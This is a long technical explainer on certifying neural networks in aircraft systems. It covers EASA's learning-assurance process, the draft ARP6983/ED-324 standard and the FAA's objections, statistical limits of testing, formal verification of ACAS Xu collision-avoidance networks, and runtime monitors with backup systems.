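The proposed replacement is learning assurance, planned activities that give confidence that errors in the data and training have been found and corrected. The model should then meet its requirements and generalise, meaning that it also performs well on inputs it was not trained on. EASA set out the activities in detail in a concept paper of March 2024, which is non-binding guidance for applicants. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the paper, which adds reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and asked for comments by 12 August.

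Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They break the requirements into finer detail down the left side, build the item at the bottom, and test it against each level of requirements up the right side. Learning assurance adds a second V to make a W. The first V runs down from the requirements to the data and training, then up to checks on the trained model. The second runs down from the trained model to a version that runs on aircraft hardware, then up to tests of that version in the complete system. In practice, engineers go back and forth many times, because they may need to collect more data after a disappointing test result.

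The W applies to the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need. In the camera system, it would include the software that crops and rescales each image before the network receives it. If that software rescales images differently from the software used in training, the network may fail even though neither the network nor the rescaling code has a fault. Assuring them as a single unit makes such a mismatch easier to find.

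The hazard assessment stays much as it was, and its grades still determine how rigorous the development has to be.

### Defining where the model has to work

The first step is to define the operational design domain, the range of conditions and inputs in which the function is designed to work. EASA distinguishes this from the operational domain of the whole system. A camera system might be installed on an aircraft that flies day and night while its network is designed only for daylight. The network's domain also includes image properties that a pilot would not normally list, such as contrast and blur from camera vibration. The acceptable range for one condition can depend on another. Engineers occasionally make the network's domain wider than the system's because the extra examples improve the network's performance.

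EASA requires applicants to define these parameters but doesn't prescribe how. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) describe a method for defining them, which they developed at the German Aerospace Center and tried on collision avoidance. The advisory table of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, is difficult to store on today's certified avionics. A neural network can approximate the table in much less memory, but it does not reproduce every entry exactly.

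They begin with the people who will use the system and the situations it will meet. They then define the domain of the whole system, work out which of its functions the network performs, and derive the network's own domain from that. The result is a table. These entries are invented, but the columns follow the method:

| Parameter | Included or excluded | Range | Expected distribution | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
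| Distance to the other aircraft | Included | 0.2 to 10 nautical miles | Mostly above 3 | Transponder replies |
| Altitude difference | Included | Up to 4,000 feet | Clustered near multiples of 1,000 feet | Altitude reports |
| Other aircraft nearby | Excluded | More than one | Not applicable | Transponder replies |

The distribution column matters because a model can stay within every range and still do much worse than its tests predicted. Suppose a network gives the wrong advisory in 1 per cent of ordinary encounters and 20 per cent of encounters with a fast-climbing aircraft. If fast climbers make up 2 per cent of the test data, the measured error is:

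0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 1.4%

At an airport where they make up 20 per cent of encounters, the error is:

0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 20% = 4.8%

The source column helps engineers trace errors to a particular sensor and decide whether the aircraft's sensors can cover the domain.

Werner and colleagues report that their domain for the collision-avoidance network was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. That is encouraging, but they don't show that the extra detail makes the network safer. The method also leaves some classifications to the developers' judgement. Its most fragile assumption is that any condition missing from the system-level table doesn't affect the system. Somebody has to check this assumption, and the missing conditions most likely to cause trouble are those nobody thought of.

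### Setting requirements for the data

Since the data stand in for many of the requirements, they need requirements of their own. EASA asks the applicant to specify, among other things:

- how accurate the data must be, and at what resolution;
- how people or software should label them;
- how engineers can trace each item back to its origin, through every change made to it;
- how to prevent corruption while storing and transmitting them;
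- how completely they must cover the operational design domain, and how closely they must match real conditions;
- how independent the training and test data must be of each other.

The applicant then collects and labels the data, and must show at each stage that the data still meet these requirements. Mistakes can occur at almost any stage. A company might train the network on images from one model of camera and install another in the aircraft, or discard images as defective when they accurately show bad weather. When some conditions are too rare or dangerous to photograph, engineers can add simulated images or altered copies of real ones. EASA prefers the test data to be real where possible. It makes an exception for a network that imitates an existing detailed model, because that model can supply all the examples.

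Completeness is one of the hardest requirements to check. One method that EASA describes is to divide each parameter into intervals and count the examples in every combination. With ten parameters and ten intervals each, there are 10¹⁰ combinations, so most will be empty in any data set that a company could afford. EASA's later check on the model's performance calls for coverage of every *pair* of parameters. Ten parameters make 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations:

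45 × 100 = 4,500

A company can realistically collect examples of 4,500 combinations. But the data could include low sun with haze, haze with a distant aircraft, and low sun with a distant aircraft, yet contain no example with all three.

Completeness is harder still to judge for images, because nobody can list every possible background as a set of parameters. Engineers can use some statistical methods to compress the images into two or three dimensions, then plot them and look for clusters and empty patches. EASA accepts that completeness has to be judged case by case, usually with a lot of expert work.

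A complete data set may also be unrepresentative. The network may need thousands of examples to learn to recognise aircraft near thunderstorms, which would make thunderstorms a far larger share of the data than of flying time. The average error on a test set with the same proportions would be misleading. The applicant therefore needs enough examples of each condition to train and test the network, and a way to weight the results by how often each condition occurs.

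### Splitting the data and training the model

Engineers divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's parameters, the validation set to compare versions of it, and the test set to measure the chosen version's performance. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the other two.

Testing a network on images that were not in its training set can still give a misleading result. A camera filming at 30 frames per second produces nearly identical consecutive images. If engineers assign frames to the training and test sets at random, the test set will contain close copies of training images, and the network will score well partly because it has memorised them. It is much safer to assign whole flights, so that every frame from a flight goes into the same set.

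The test set can also lose its independence through use. If the network does badly on the test and the engineers change the network in response, they have begun to fit it to the test. EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set and require a new one, which is expensive when each test set requires more flying.

Before training, the applicant has to state the type of model, the training procedure, how it will set the model's initial parameters, and the performance it expects. Afterwards it records the results and shows that it can reproduce the training. A very simple network may be unable to distinguish aircraft from birds, while a very flexible one may learn accidental details of the training images and change considerably if a few images are replaced. EASA allows an applicant to choose a simpler model with a slightly higher error if it still meets the performance requirement, because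 simple models are usually easier to explain and may generalise better.

Training ends at this point. The current guidance does not cover models that continue to learn in service, and EASA will not accept them for now.

### Verifying the trained model

The main test is how well the model performs on the test set. EASA also asks whether the model is stable, so that a little sensor noise does not change its answer, and whether it still works in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. The applicant should try inputs from outside the operational design domain and inputs chosen to mislead the model. Training should be stable too, because if a different random starting point produces a network that behaves quite differently, a good result may have been partly luck.

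The most mathematical objective is to give a quantified limit on generalisation. The quantity to limit is the gap between the error that engineers measure during development and the error the model will have in service:

gap = |error in service − error on the training data|

Nobody can know the error in service beforehand, so the limit is a statement of probability, such as a 95 per cent chance that the gap is below one percentage point. One classical formula, which EASA gives as an example, is:

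gap < √[(d × ln(2N ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ N]

Here N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, for example 0.05. The remaining quantity, d, measures how flexible the type of model is, and for a large neural network it can easily be a million or more. With d at one million, the formula gives:

| Training examples | Limit on the gap |
| --- | --- |
| 1 million | 83 percentage points |
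| 100 million | 23 percentage points |
| About 124 billion | 1 percentage point |

This formula guarantees only that a network that was wrong on 1 per cent of its million training images will be wrong on no more than 84 per cent of new ones. Real networks usually do far better. The limit is so high because it has to cover every model of that type, including ones that merely memorise. EASA acknowledges that limits of this kind are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it points applicants to limits based on a large, separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity.

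Both kinds of limit assume that the inputs in service come from the same distribution as the data. If the airline starts flying somewhere with very different weather, neither limit applies, even if all the conditions are within the stated ranges.

### Moving the model to the aircraft

Engineers train neural networks on powerful computers but must then run them on much smaller ones. They freeze the learned weights, remove the parts needed only for training, and convert the model to a format that the aircraft's computer can use. They may also store each weight less precisely or delete connections that seem to contribute little.

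A small loss of precision can change the system's answer. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and engineers store the 100 numbers that multiply them, which lie between −1 and 1, in 8 bits each. The available values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes each number by up to about 0.004. The errors could add up to 0.39, but if they are independent they will largely cancel and typically leave about 0.02. If the system reports an aircraft whenever the total is above 0.5, an image that scored 0.51 before rounding may score 0.49 afterward, and the aircraft will no longer appear on the pilot's screen.

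EASA treats a change of this kind as part of the learning process if it affects the model's behaviour, so the applicant has to verify the model with the change included. Later changes should preserve the model's behaviour within a stated tolerance. The applicant can follow DO-178C for the program that runs the model, with some additions for matters such as memory. Graphics processors suit neural networks well, but their timing can be hard to predict, and EASA says they will need guidance that does not exist yet.

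The applicant then has to show that the converted model behaves like the trained one. It lists the properties that should stay the same, runs the test set again on the converted model, and repeats the checks on noise and adverse conditions. It tests the constituent on the aircraft's computer and then with the real sensors and surrounding systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that engineers have to put the software and hardware together before they can check whether the two models match, because examining the individual pieces isn't enough.

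An unchanged average score is weak evidence that a model still behaves the same way. It might get 100 images in 10,000 wrong both before and after the move, but 60 of the later errors might be on images it used to get right. If those 60 images all show aircraft in haze, the move has created a new hazard without changing the score. Comparing the two models' results image by image would reveal the hazard.

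Finally, the applicant checks that it has completed all these steps and rechecks whether the operational design domain was right.

### The draft standard, ARP6983/ED-324

EASA's concept paper describes what applicants should show. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, is writing a more detailed standard on how to show it. The standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, uses the W-shaped process and the concept of a machine-learning constituent. It is meant to fit between ARP4754B for systems and DO-178C for software.

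The committee described the draft to the FAA in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue would cover equipment on aircraft, with or without a crew, as well as air traffic control systems on the ground. Its limits are strict:

- It covers only supervised learning, in which the training examples come with the correct answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service.
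- It goes no higher than DAL C, the level for functions whose failure would be major. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.
- It leaves out human factors and information security, which separate groups are studying.

The limit at DAL C would exclude a network that could fly the aircraft into the runway by itself. The camera system that points out traffic might qualify, if the hazard assessment classified a missed or false detection as no worse than major. That classification would probably depend on the pilots still looking out of the window, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt how consistently they would. The standard does not cover human factors, so the applicant would have to support this assumption by other means. The gap in security also matters, because someone who can alter the training data can change the model's behaviour without touching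 its code.

In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which covers the European half of the committee, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Some documents give an earlier target of June 2026. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from 1 August to mid-September. A report of worked use cases, once planned for the second quarter of 2026, is now due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have the standard some months before the examples. Another report due that month will look at what reinforcement learning would require.

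### The FAA's objection

Both regulators took part in the committee's work, but neither has fully endorsed the result. EASA's main worry is whether the standard will be ready in time for its rulemaking. The FAA objects to the approach. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, it thinks the draft focuses too much on how a company develops a model and too little on evaluating the installed model. EUROCAE's consultation notice called the document a "process standard".

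In meetings with the industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. An applicant would set requirements for each and provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. Most have a counterpart in EASA's objectives:

| FAA characteristic | Meaning | Closest EASA objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely the output matches the correct answers in the data | Performance on the test set |
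| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Tests against requirements and with inputs from outside the domain |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions in use | Limits on generalisation |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the calculated output is | The probability attached to those limits |
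| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Stability |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid values of the input | Completeness of the data |

The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give the evidence, and less about which evidence to collect. The standard's drafters told the FAA that their approach already has system-level safeguards. A hazard assessment comes first, the requirements become stricter as the possible harm increases, and the limit at DAL C keeps the method away from the most dangerous functions while it is new. They also argued that the standard is based on performance, because safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". They said a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

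The last two arguments are the weakest. A network that is wrong on 1 per cent of images may still meet its requirements, so "correct" means something different than it does for a conventional program. Good average performance doesn't establish safety either, because an average error counts a missed aircraft 200 feet away the same as one on the horizon, although the nearer one matters much more.

The FAA has a strong point about training. Two teams can follow the same process with the same data, start from different random numbers, and end up with different networks. Both might score 99 per cent, but one could make scattered errors while the other misses nearly every aircraft that appears near the sun. Their process records would look much the same, so an assessor would have to examine the finished networks to tell them apart. This is less of a problem for software developed under DO-178C,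 because an assessor can at least read the finished code.

But results from the finished model are reliable only if the data behind them are sound. If frames from the same flights ended up in both the training and test sets, the model would appear precise, with a low expected error. An assessor could find the mistake only in the records of how the company collected and divided its data, which is the kind of evidence the draft standard emphasises. The FAA includes data completeness in its own list, which suggests that it doesn't expect to judge a model entirely by its outputs.

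## What testing and mathematical proof can show about a neural network

The FAA would rather evaluate a finished network than review how a company developed it. The most direct evaluation is to run the network for a long time and count its failures. Suppose engineers run it for n hours and see none. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour:

probability of no failures = e^(−λn)

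This probability is 5 per cent when λn is about 3. At any higher rate, the engineers would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate. The table applies this to the FAA's limits for failure conditions, for aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year:

| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours required | Time for a fleet of 1,000 |
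| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | About five weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

The FAA does not ask for a failure rate for software, so no applicant has to produce these hours. Engineers can read conventional code and trace it to requirements, but neither method helps much with a neural network, so the test results matter more. Testing looks feasible for major failure conditions, the most severe category that the draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 would cover. But an applicant would not have a fleet of 1,000 aircraft before approval unless airlines agreed to carry the network with its output hidden from the pilots and someone checked its answers afterwards.

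Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Fixing faults during testing has limited benefit. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, programmers removed six faults from a program, and its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. The remaining faults were rarer and took longer to find. By extrapolation, the programmers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

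The other paper asks what a person should believe after a run of good results. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, someone who starts with no other information should reason as follows:

chance of surviving another t hours = hours already survived ÷ (hours already survived + t)

With no other evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about a 1 per cent chance of failing in the next ten. Good additional evidence would justify more confidence, but a development method's past record adds little. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11-in-12 chance of success. That weakens any argument that a network must be safe because the company followed a good process.

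Retraining a neural network also makes it hard to justify counting the old version's flight hours as evidence that the new version is safe, because retraining may change every number in the network. After a small repair to conventional code, engineers can at least see which lines changed.

### When testing can show more

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence, so they reject some readers' interpretation of these papers as setting a fixed limit. Faster computers also let engineers simulate far more operation than they could in 1993. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the system's outputs is correct.

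Testing also takes less time for a function that runs rarely. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years is for a system that processes ten inputs a second. If the system received one input a day, and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, testing would take only about 16 months. An aid that recommends a diversion airport once per flight is closer to this case than an autopilot is. But the testing would still involve more than 400 million cases, and somebody would have to know the right airport for each one.

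### How many images are enough

A network that reads camera images will make some mistakes, so engineers usually measure how often it is wrong instead of waiting for a first failure. The simplest limit on the measurement error is:

n ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here n is the number of test samples, ε is the acceptable gap between the measured and true error rates, and δ is the chance of exceeding that gap. For a gap of one percentage point and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding it:

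n ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445

But the formula requires independent samples, and images from the same approach are not independent. At 30 frames a second, the last two minutes of an approach produce 3,600 images, so six approaches would produce more than 18,445. But all the images from one approach show the same runway in the same light through the same lens, so if the network misses the runway in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

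Statisticians can estimate how many independent images such a batch is worth:

equivalent independent images = m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

In this formula, m is the number of images per approach and r is the correlation between errors on two of them. With 3,600 images per approach and a correlation of only 0.1, each approach provides about as much evidence as ten independent images. The applicant then needs roughly 1,850 approaches instead of six, and even more if many are to the same airport on the same day.

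Rare conditions are a bigger problem, because accidents are more likely in some of them. Suppose the applicant does collect 18,445 independent approaches, and one in 1,000, or about 18, involves low sun on a wet runway. Failing on all 18 would raise the network's overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Even if the network succeeds on all of them, its true failure rate in that condition could still be 15 per cent. To measure that rate to within one percentage point, the applicant would need 18,445 approaches in low sun on a wet runway. Collecting that many by random sampling would take more than 18 million approaches.

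### What EASA's research project found

EASA commissioned a two-year project to try out methods for meeting its learning-assurance objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out as the MLEAP Consortium and published the *MLEAP Final Report* in May 2024. They tried the methods on three systems: one that transcribes air traffic control speech, one that finds damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

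The formulas gave precise limits on how much worse moderately sized networks would do on new data, but the limits for deep networks were inconclusive. Some of the measures that researchers use to predict generalisation even gave better scores to networks that generalised worse.

The researchers also doubted that standard accuracy figures mean much to an airline or a regulator. The damage detector had a target of 95 per cent accuracy, but that figure does not show which 5 per cent of cases it would get wrong.

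Data completeness was even harder to assess. The MLEAP Consortium identified more than 15 factors that affect it and surveyed over 80 references, but no method it tested could isolate the effect of even a few of those factors. Experts had to interpret the results carefully, and the methods gave nothing useful for speech. A fundamental difficulty is that an engineer can't know whether data are complete without knowing the full range of what can happen.

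Robustness means performing well despite noise or unusual inputs. Engineers could usually prove it only near a particular input, except in networks with very few inputs. The consortium recommended combining proofs with statistical tests. Numalis sells a tool for this kind of proof and so had an interest in a favourable verdict, which makes the admission of the method's limits more believable.

### From a table to 45 small networks

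Most of the best-known proofs about aviation networks concern ACAS Xu, which selects advisories from a table like that of ACAS X. Seven quantities describe each encounter:

- the distance to the other aircraft, or intruder;
- the direction of the intruder;
- the intruder's heading;
- the speed of each aircraft, which makes two quantities;
- the time until they are no longer safely separated in height;
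- the previous advisory.

For each combination, the table scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. They made a separate network for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories, 45 in all. Each network has five inputs, 300 neurons in six layers, and roughly 13,000 adjustable numbers. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

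The networks do not match the table exactly. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2018 paper on the method, describes a simulated encounter in which the network alerted seven seconds before the table did, and the aircraft avoided a near-collision as a result. One favourable example doesn't establish that the network is safer, since it could alert too late in other encounters.

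Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the system had failed in none of them, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be two per million encounters, provided the simulated encounters resembled real ones. But the system might still give a wrong advisory in a situation that fell between the simulated ones.

### How a proof covers every input

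The neurons in these networks are simple. Each calculates a weighted sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is negative. Here is an invented network with two such neurons, which calculates the strength of an alarm from the distance d to an intruder in nautical miles:

alarm = max(0, 3 − d) − max(0, 2 − d)

Each neuron is either on or off, which divides all the distances from 0 to 10 miles into three cases:

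| Distance | First neuron | Second neuron | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 2 | On | On | (3 − d) − (2 − d) = 1 |
| 2 to 3 | On | Off | 3 − d |
| More than 3 | Off | Off | 0 |

Suppose the alarm sounds when the result is above 0.5. The first row proves that it sounds at every distance within 2 miles, including those nobody tested. The second row disproves the claim that it never sounds beyond 2 miles. The counterexample is 2.2 miles, where the result is 0.8.

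With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to avoid most of them. An engineer gives their program a range of inputs and a forbidden output. The program then:

1. writes the weighted sums as linear equations, and ignores for the moment the rule that negative sums become zero;
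2. finds values that satisfy the equations, using a long-established procedure called the simplex method;
3. looks for neurons whose values break the rule, and adjusts them;
4. splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case if it has adjusted the same neuron five times without success;
5. stops when it finds an input that produces the forbidden output, or when it has ruled out every case.

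After Reluplex had split on about 10 per cent of the neurons, the equations often determined the rest. It can still be very slow in the worst case, because no known method is always fast for this class of problem. In a comparison on eight simple questions about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose tool answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

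### What Reluplex proved and found

Katz and colleagues then checked ten more demanding properties. These are seven of them:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
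| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With a large height difference, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With a large height difference after a "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

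The program also proved the other three, each for a single network. The first property alone took about 110 hours of computing.

The last failure in the table was a real defect. Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the original lookup table, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. The researchers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row were harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after advising a turn, they may advise another even when the intruder is far away. The researchers accepted this behavior, so the property they had written down was stricter than they needed.

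Katz and colleagues also tested how far they could change the inputs without changing the advisory, starting from five arbitrary encounters. For three, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 in any input, on the scale the network uses, altered the advisory. For the other two, a change of 0.05 was enough to alter it. Each proof covers only one encounter and inputs close to it. To cover all inputs at once, the program has to compare two copies of the network, which they managed only for small networks.

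The program used for these proofs rounded its calculations to save time. It kept track of the rounding error, but the researchers acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct answer. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the network aboard the aircraft rounds its calculations. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties of software later turned out to be false.

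### From a correct advisory to a safe encounter

None of the properties in the table guarantees that the aircraft will miss each other. Even if "strong right" is the advisory that the designers intended, it will not prevent a collision if it comes too late.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) came closer to checking whether a network's advisories are safe. For each advisory, they worked out the encounters in which it would be safe, and approximated the boundaries of that region with straight lines so that Reluplex could use them. They then searched their networks for advisories outside the safe regions and found thousands. They had trained these networks on a made-up policy, so the result is not a count of defects in ACAS X, but it suggests that a network trained to imitate a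 table can contain many errors that its designers don't know about.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) showed that they could prove networks safe over whole encounters, for either horizontal or vertical manoeuvres. Their method divides the possible positions of the aircraft into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool works out every advisory the network could issue, and the researchers calculate every cell the aircraft could reach next. They repeat this until the encounter is over. If no path leads to a collision, the system is safe for all the starting positions covered.

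Their proof assumes that the aircraft stay within set limits on how they manoeuvre. When the researchers relaxed those limits, some encounters could become unsafe, although changes such as making the system quicker to alert could restore the guarantee. Use in an airliner would need separate evidence that the assumption holds. At Überlingen, TCAS issued advisories that would have kept the aircraft apart, but one crew did not follow them.

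### The network that did not turn away

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a study in which Cofer, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to examine a collision-avoidance network that Boeing had trained by reinforcement learning. This network was separate from ACAS Xu and was not trained to imitate a table.

As expected, the network always turned its aircraft away from the intruder when the two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. But Marabou also found a case in which the network did not turn its aircraft away from an approaching intruder that was already at the minimum distance.

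A random simulation might easily have missed that case, so the study gives developers a good reason to use such tools during development. The failure also shows a danger of learning by trial and error, which rewards a network for doing well over many encounters. One bad response may lower the total reward too little for training to correct it.

### What recent tools can handle

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. Some can now analyse image networks with millions of adjustable numbers, though usually only for small changes to one chosen image. Researchers compare the tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports one run of 16 problems in which every property tested was false. The fastest tools found a counterexample in about six seconds, others took up to 18, and some gave no answer.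 These times are a poor guide to how long a proof would take, because finding one bad input is often much easier than proving that there are none.

The methods are also spreading to other kinds of network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for verifying convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images. In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods, or mathematical proofs about software, could support learning assurance. Their example was a network that estimates how much longer a piece of equipment will last. One useful property of such a network is that its estimate should move in the right direction. For example, it should never rise when a sensor shows more wear.

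Cofer, who works for Collins, argues that regulators could start with small networks that have a few numerical inputs and eventually accept them even at DAL A. The draft standard would not allow any network above DAL C. His case is strongest where engineers can test every possible input. If a network has five inputs and the avionics round each one to 30 values, there are 30⁵, or 24.3 million, possible combinations. A computer could check them all, so the network would never receive an untested input. But rounding makes the network less precise, and somebody still has to know the correct answer for each combination.

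### Why proofs about camera images are weaker

An engineer can specify a dangerous encounter in Reluplex with a few ranges, such as "distance below 2,000 metres". Engineers have no similar way to express "any image that contains a runway" as ranges for a million pixels, so they choose a real image and prove that the network gives the same answer if every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker.

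Such a proof covers an enormous number of images, but most of them look like the original with faint noise. Suppose the proof allows each pixel to change by 2 brightness levels out of 255. If the aircraft moves sideways enough to shift the picture by one pixel, some pixels along the runway's edge will change from dark asphalt to white paint, a difference of perhaps 200 levels. The proof doesn't cover this new image, even though it shows the same runway from almost the same place. It also doesn't cover an image with a raindrop on the lens. Proving the property for 10,000 images covers only those images and very slight variations of them, which leaves out nearly all real images.

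One alternative Cofer suggests is describing scenes instead of pixels. Engineers would write scripts that vary the weather, the light and the position of the aircraft, generate images from them, and measure how many of the possible scenes they covered. This would help them find gaps in the data, but it is a form of testing, and the results would depend on how closely the generated images resembled real ones.

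Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in use. This is true even of the small collision-avoidance networks. If a sensor reports 5 miles when the intruder is 1 mile away, the network may give the advisory that engineers proved correct for 5 miles.

An engineer can also prove the wrong property. Suppose the property requires the aircraft to turn whenever an intruder comes within 2 miles. A network that always turned towards the intruder would pass. Adding "away from the intruder" fixes that mistake, but the aircraft might still turn into the path of a third aircraft. The tool checks only what the engineer wrote, so someone who understands air traffic has to review the properties, just as they would review the requirements for conventional software.

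### The FAA's 2026 review

In June 2026 the FAA published *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a review of ways to check machine learning in aircraft. It covers existing verification and validation methods and newer approaches, including in-flight checks and plans for what the aircraft should do when a model fails. It concludes that certification needs significant advances before machine learning can safely perform safety-critical functions. The review calls for AI-specific standards and certification processes, better ways to handle uncertainty in a model's output, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems.

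The researchers finished this work in September 2024, 21 months before publication, so the review is a poor guide to what the newest tools can do. Faster tools would not resolve the review's concern about how people work with these systems, because a proof about a network does not cover the pilot who has to act on the network's advice.

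## Monitors and backup systems that limit a wrong output

Testing and proof can reduce a neural network's mistakes, but they can't rule out mistakes in a network that reads camera images, so engineers can also try to stop a wrong output from affecting the aircraft. They add a runtime monitor, a separate function that checks the network's inputs or outputs in flight. When a check fails, a switch disconnects the network and connects a simpler backup developed and tested by conventional methods.

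The published practice for this design is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269. ASTM is a standards organisation, and its committee wrote F3269 with drones in mind, though parts of it may also suit aircraft with crews. The network is an example of what F3269 calls a complex function, which can be anything that has not been through normal aviation assurance. Four fully assured parts surround it:

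- an input manager, which rejects invalid sensor data, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees;
- the safety monitor;
- the switch;
- one or more recovery functions, which are the backups.

The designer sets two limits. The outer limit marks where the aircraft would become unsafe. The monitor switches to the backup when the aircraft reaches the inner limit, so that the backup has time to act. Once the aircraft is back inside the inner limit, the monitor may return control to the network. If the backup can't keep the aircraft inside the outer limit, the whole system has failed.

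The monitor and the backup limit a wrong output only in conditions where both work. If each works in 95 per cent of conditions, both may work in as few as 90 per cent. ASTM requires the designer to work out which conditions these are and make sure nobody uses the system outside them.

US Air Force F-16s already use one version of the design, in which the pilot is the complex function. The pilot flies normally until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then takes over, performs a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control when the flight path is clear of the terrain.

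### What the monitor can check

Conventional software can check whether some inputs are outside the operational design domain. Daedalean, a Swiss company, built a camera-based landing aid for small aircraft and studied it in a joint project with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that uses satellite navigation to check whether the aircraft is between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 5 degrees to either side. The monitor also measures the brightness, contrast and sharpness of each image.

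However, a few measurements can't fully describe an image. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and an unusual image can still have normal brightness. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, also warn against correcting images before checking them. Software can brighten a dark image until it passes the check, but the image may still lack the detail the network needs.

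One way to detect unfamiliar images is to train a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild familiar ones. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data. Another way is to use the confidence that many networks calculate with each answer. This works only if the confidence is accurate, meaning that about 70 per cent of answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right. Cima and colleagues note that the confidence of modern networks is often inaccurate unless engineers adjust the networks after training.

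The monitor can also check for implausible outputs. If the landing aid places the aircraft 200 metres to the left of where it was a sixth of a second earlier, the output must be wrong. This check will not catch an error that stays constant.

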